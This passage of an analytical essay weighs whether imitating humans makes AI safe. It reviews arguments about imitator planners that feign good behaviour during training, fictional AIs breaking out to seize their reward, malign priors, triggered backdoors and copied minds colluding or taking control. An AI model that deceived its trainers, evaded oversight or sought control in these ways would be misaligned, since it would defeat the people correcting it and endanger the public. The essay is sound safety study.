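Because this sum is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop. Cohen and colleagues simulated one example, in which an employee of a travel agency picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 candidate models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The formula greatly overstates how much the imitator asked in this example. If all the candidates start with equal weight, it allows a sum of about 2 × 10^50.

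A real assistant would face far more variety than three clients present. It would also ask the human most often in unfamiliar situations, where the human may not know what to do either. If a thousand copies each act once a second and ask once in a thousand actions, the human will receive an average of one question per second.

### When the machine can't do what the human does

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano argues that most machines will not be able to match a person exactly in any complicated activity. He sees the appeal of a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it, since it would never plan to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. But if an exact copy is impossible, the closest achievable copy may be bad.

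He imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks that slowly, so by many measures of similarity the best imitation is a robot that knocks the pile over every time.

The result is almost as bad if the person occasionally stacks slowly, say once in 1,000 attempts. One common measure of dissimilarity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

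average over the robot's attempts of ln(robot's probability of the outcome / person's probability of it)

A robot that always fails scores ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, and one that always stacks slowly scores ln(1/0.001), or 6.9. A robot that fails 98% of the time gets the lowest score. This is only a nuisance with blocks, but the same measure would favour an imitation surgeon that lost nearly every patient, if losing patients was the only part of the real surgeon's behaviour it could reproduce. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's bounds avoid the problem by assuming that the imitator can take any action the human can and has a correct model of the human to learn.

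Christiano mainly suggests rewarding the machine for good results, or for actions that a human rater considers close to the intended ones. The robot would then learn to stack slowly. But this brings back the risks of reward-based training, which are the reason for preferring imitation. His objection weakens as imitators improve, but it will still apply wherever a machine is less capable than a person.

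### Six arguments that an imitator could be dangerous

Cohen and Hutter also respond to six specific arguments against their view. The oldest comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Yudkowsky argued against the common assumption that an oracle would need no goals, since it has to decide what to think about, which information to gather and which of many possible answers to give. Those decisions require a powerful search, which he considered dangerous unless it is guided by human values. The corresponding worry about imitation is that a system trying to predict people accurately would take control of humanity to get more computers for the task.

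Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor's internal choices have never had a visible effect on anything but the prediction. For example, part of a model might choose whether to consider a writer's age or profession before predicting the next word. Either choice changes the prediction and the calculation then ends, so the simplest account is that these choices affect only the prediction. An account in which they also affect the outside world needs an extra link, and the model has no evidence for one. Even a great deal of information about the Earth and its computers doesn't supply that link, because it doesn't show what would happen if the model chose differently.

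This is a good reply when the model predicts fixed records. The reply is weaker when the model's outputs come back as inputs, as they do when the model runs on its own or uses tools. The model's choices then visibly affect what it receives next, and learning about those effects improves its predictions.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2023 Twitter post, writing that a system able to simulate a human doing mathematics or planning must itself be able to do mathematics or plan. In Cohen and Hutter's version of this argument, the planner inside the imitator then takes control of humanity to achieve its goal. But they point out that a planner takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and only returns a plan. If a model simulates a thief planning a bank robbery, the plan remains a set of numbers in memory unless something else carries it out. Human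 planning is also lazier than the kind that would use every available resource.

The reply succeeds against the takeover step, but Yudkowsky's post doesn't include that step. His narrower claim, that the model can plan, still stands, and later training can put that ability to other uses. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual penalty for departing from the original model doesn't reliably control an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The penalty can be too small when the original model is uncertain about the person it imitates. If the person would take a disastrous action once in a million times, the penalty for always taking it should be ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. An uncertain model might put the probability at 1%, which lowers the penalty to about 4.6, and a large enough reward can outweigh that.

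David Krueger worried in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that an imitator would learn to plan slightly wrongly. He reasoned that human decisions come from planning, so a good imitator should learn something close to the human planning process. People plan over a limited time and want limited amounts of things, and an imitator that missed those limits might pursue a goal without end. Krueger was very uncertain how much this mattered and noted that small mistakes might be harmless.

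Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever behaved like an unlimited planner, so the records are strong evidence against that explanation. Suppose a person goes home at six on 95% of working days, and an unlimited planner would do so on 1%. Each such evening multiplies the odds in favour of the limited planner by 95, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 6 × 10^19. Krueger has since suggested that a neural network might learn to plan before it learns human limits, and be dangerous in between. But a behaviour cloner only predicts recorded actions during training, and its developers can wait until training ends before letting it act.

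The remaining difficulty is that the records don't cover situations that would test some human limits. If people plan only a few decades ahead because they expect to die, their behaviour doesn't show how far ahead they would plan if they didn't expect to die, and no amount of evidence from ordinary working days can settle that.

Gwern Branwen made his argument in a short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). A system called HQU, trained on games and text, reads about a fictional AI named Clippy that turns against people to make paperclips. HQU's circumstances match Clippy's, so it assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It calculates that Clippy could earn an enormous reward by seizing the computers that set its reward, so it begins to favour the actions Clippy would take. It treats those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, and eventually breaks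 out of its computer.

Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone deliberately sets it up, because the best explanation of human text is that humans wrote it. If a user asks for such a story, the imitator will continue it as a human author would. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so their characters' plans wouldn't work even if somebody connected the imitator's output to the internet.

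That is convincing as far as taking over the world goes. HQU also pursues reward, which a pure imitator doesn't. But an imitator may take on the role more easily than the reply suggests. Given a few words about a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 continued them with a plan to make paperclips. An imitator of many people can also outperform each of them, as the chess models did, so what a single author knows is only a rough guide to what the imitator could do. With access to real tools, it could do serious damage long before it had a workable plan for world domination.

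Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's later explanation of the argument, states that such beings would try to influence the predictor and would succeed. They could make their universe output a perfect record of human behaviour up to some critical moment, then insert an action that served their own purposes. A predictor that gave this program enough weight would output that action too.

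Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick out this particular record from all the records they might imitate. A program that describes how they pick would be shorter if it left out the beings and picked the record directly. If including them adds 20 bits, the program's weight falls by a factor of about a million. In a discussion with Cohen, Christiano answered that a civilisation could try to control many possible outputs at once, and that some of those might take fewer bits to describe than an arbitrary camera on Earth.

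Nobody can calculate these lengths, so the dispute about the ideal predictor remains open. It matters little for real systems, because no computer can run the ideal predictor and no practical network has the capacity to simulate a universe with a civilisation in it to predict someone's next action. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument could be correct for the AI systems people end up building, but is not likely to be.

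The sixth argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is about deception. Suppose a network in training comes to contain a planner with its own goal. The planner works out that training will change it if its outputs differ from a human's, so it imitates people perfectly until training ends and then pursues its goal. Good imitation during training would then be no evidence of safety.

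Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons to doubt that the argument applies to imitators. The first is that the planner has no reason to believe in a future after training. It is useful to the network only within each prediction, so it need not think of itself as lasting any longer. The second is that the planner does almost nothing, because another part of the network has to work out what a human would do and the planner only approves the result. A part that approved everything would do equally well, so training should gradually repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful.

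Both reasons have gaps. A language model's training text now includes many descriptions of how developers train and release language models, so the facts the planner needs are available to it. And training changes a parameter only if a small change to it would affect the error. If the planner approves every human-like answer with complete confidence, small changes to its parameters may have no effect, and training could leave it mostly intact. Betley and colleagues' models, which misbehaved only when a trigger appeared, also show that a network can retain harmful behaviour without displaying it, although the researchers put it there deliberately. Cohen and Hutter concede that their second reason isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design. They show that nobody has established that imitation would produce such a planner, but they don't rule it out.

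### Did people lack the will or the means?

The historical premise is weaker than it sounds because no human has had the means to gain total control over humanity. History therefore has no cases of people who could have taken control and chose not to, and the behaviour of people without the opportunity, however many there are, doesn't show what they would do with it. Several conquerors seem to have wanted to rule as much of the world as they could reach.

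Cohen and Hutter's other premise is that very few people would accept human extinction. This premise doesn't depend on opportunity in the same way, because nearly everyone cares about somebody and even a tyrant needs people to rule. Faithful imitation is therefore much less likely to lead to extinction than to tyranny. But one copied person ruling everyone else would also be a catastrophe, and the argument doesn't exclude it.

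An imitation could also be in situations that no person has been in. If it ran 100 times faster than a human brain, it would do a year of thinking in under four days. Its owners could pause it, delete it or erase its memory after every conversation. Records of human behaviour can't show how a person would react to such treatment, because nobody has experienced it.

Copying also removes an important safeguard. Suppose a plot needs 500 participants out of 1,000 people, and each person independently has a 10% chance of joining. The plot has practically no chance of success. But if all 1,000 are copies of one person, and the only uncertainty is whether that person would join, there is a 10% chance that they all join. Human societies depend heavily on people disagreeing with each other, and a large workforce copied from one trusted person would lose that protection even if the person was better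 than average.

These dangers are less severe if imitators gain power slowly. New technology usually spreads through an economy over years, and many imitators, copied from different people, could keep each other in check. Developers would also see how they handled modest amounts of power before giving them more. But as with people, good behaviour with modest power is only partial evidence of how they would behave with a great deal.

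### Would copying brains help in time?

Even a safe imitation is of limited use if dangerous AI arrives first. A faithful imitation may take more data and computing power to build than a system trained by reward, because it also has to reproduce a person's values and judgement, while the reward-trained system can ignore whatever doesn't affect its task. But a system would probably need a good model of how people think strategically before it could overpower them, and such a model would also help to build an imitation.

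Some people hope to gain time with copies of trusted researchers. If an organisation ran 100 copies of one AI safety researcher at ten times human speed, it would get 1,000 years of work every year. Even a partial emulation that could reason well for only an hour might still check proofs or look for flaws in another system's plans. Because it would share much of its structure with a human brain, researchers might also understand its motives better than those of other AI systems.

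The case against is that a partial emulation would be useful for other things before a full one was possible. To build one, researchers have to learn how the brain learns, and anyone can apply that knowledge to an ordinary AI system without copying a particular person. The parts of the brain responsible for reasoning also may not become understandable at the same time as the parts responsible for caution or affection. A company could copy only the reasoning parts and train the result by reinforcement learning. Branwen hopes that brain data would produce human-level AI much sooner, which should concern anyone who wants emulation to come first.

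So far there is little sign of either effect. Jin, Zhu and colleagues' network, wired like a fly's brain, is a small example of brain data speeding up reinforcement learning, but AI has advanced rapidly with very little help from neuroscience. Emulation research is therefore probably not speeding up dangerous AI much at present. That could change if researchers discovered how the brain learns from so few examples.

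The hoped-for benefits are further away, since even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. A partial emulation able to do research would presumably come sooner, but nobody has built one for any mammal. Today's imitations of individual researchers capture little of their thinking. If Byrnes is right about long-term learning, imitating behaviour won't produce a safety researcher who keeps improving for months or years.

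The balance also depends on which work is funded. Better ways to check an emulation against a living brain would make a future copy safer and do little for ordinary AI. A general account of how brains learn would help both emulation and ordinary AI, but AI companies could use it immediately, whereas copying a researcher would still require emulating the rest of the brain.
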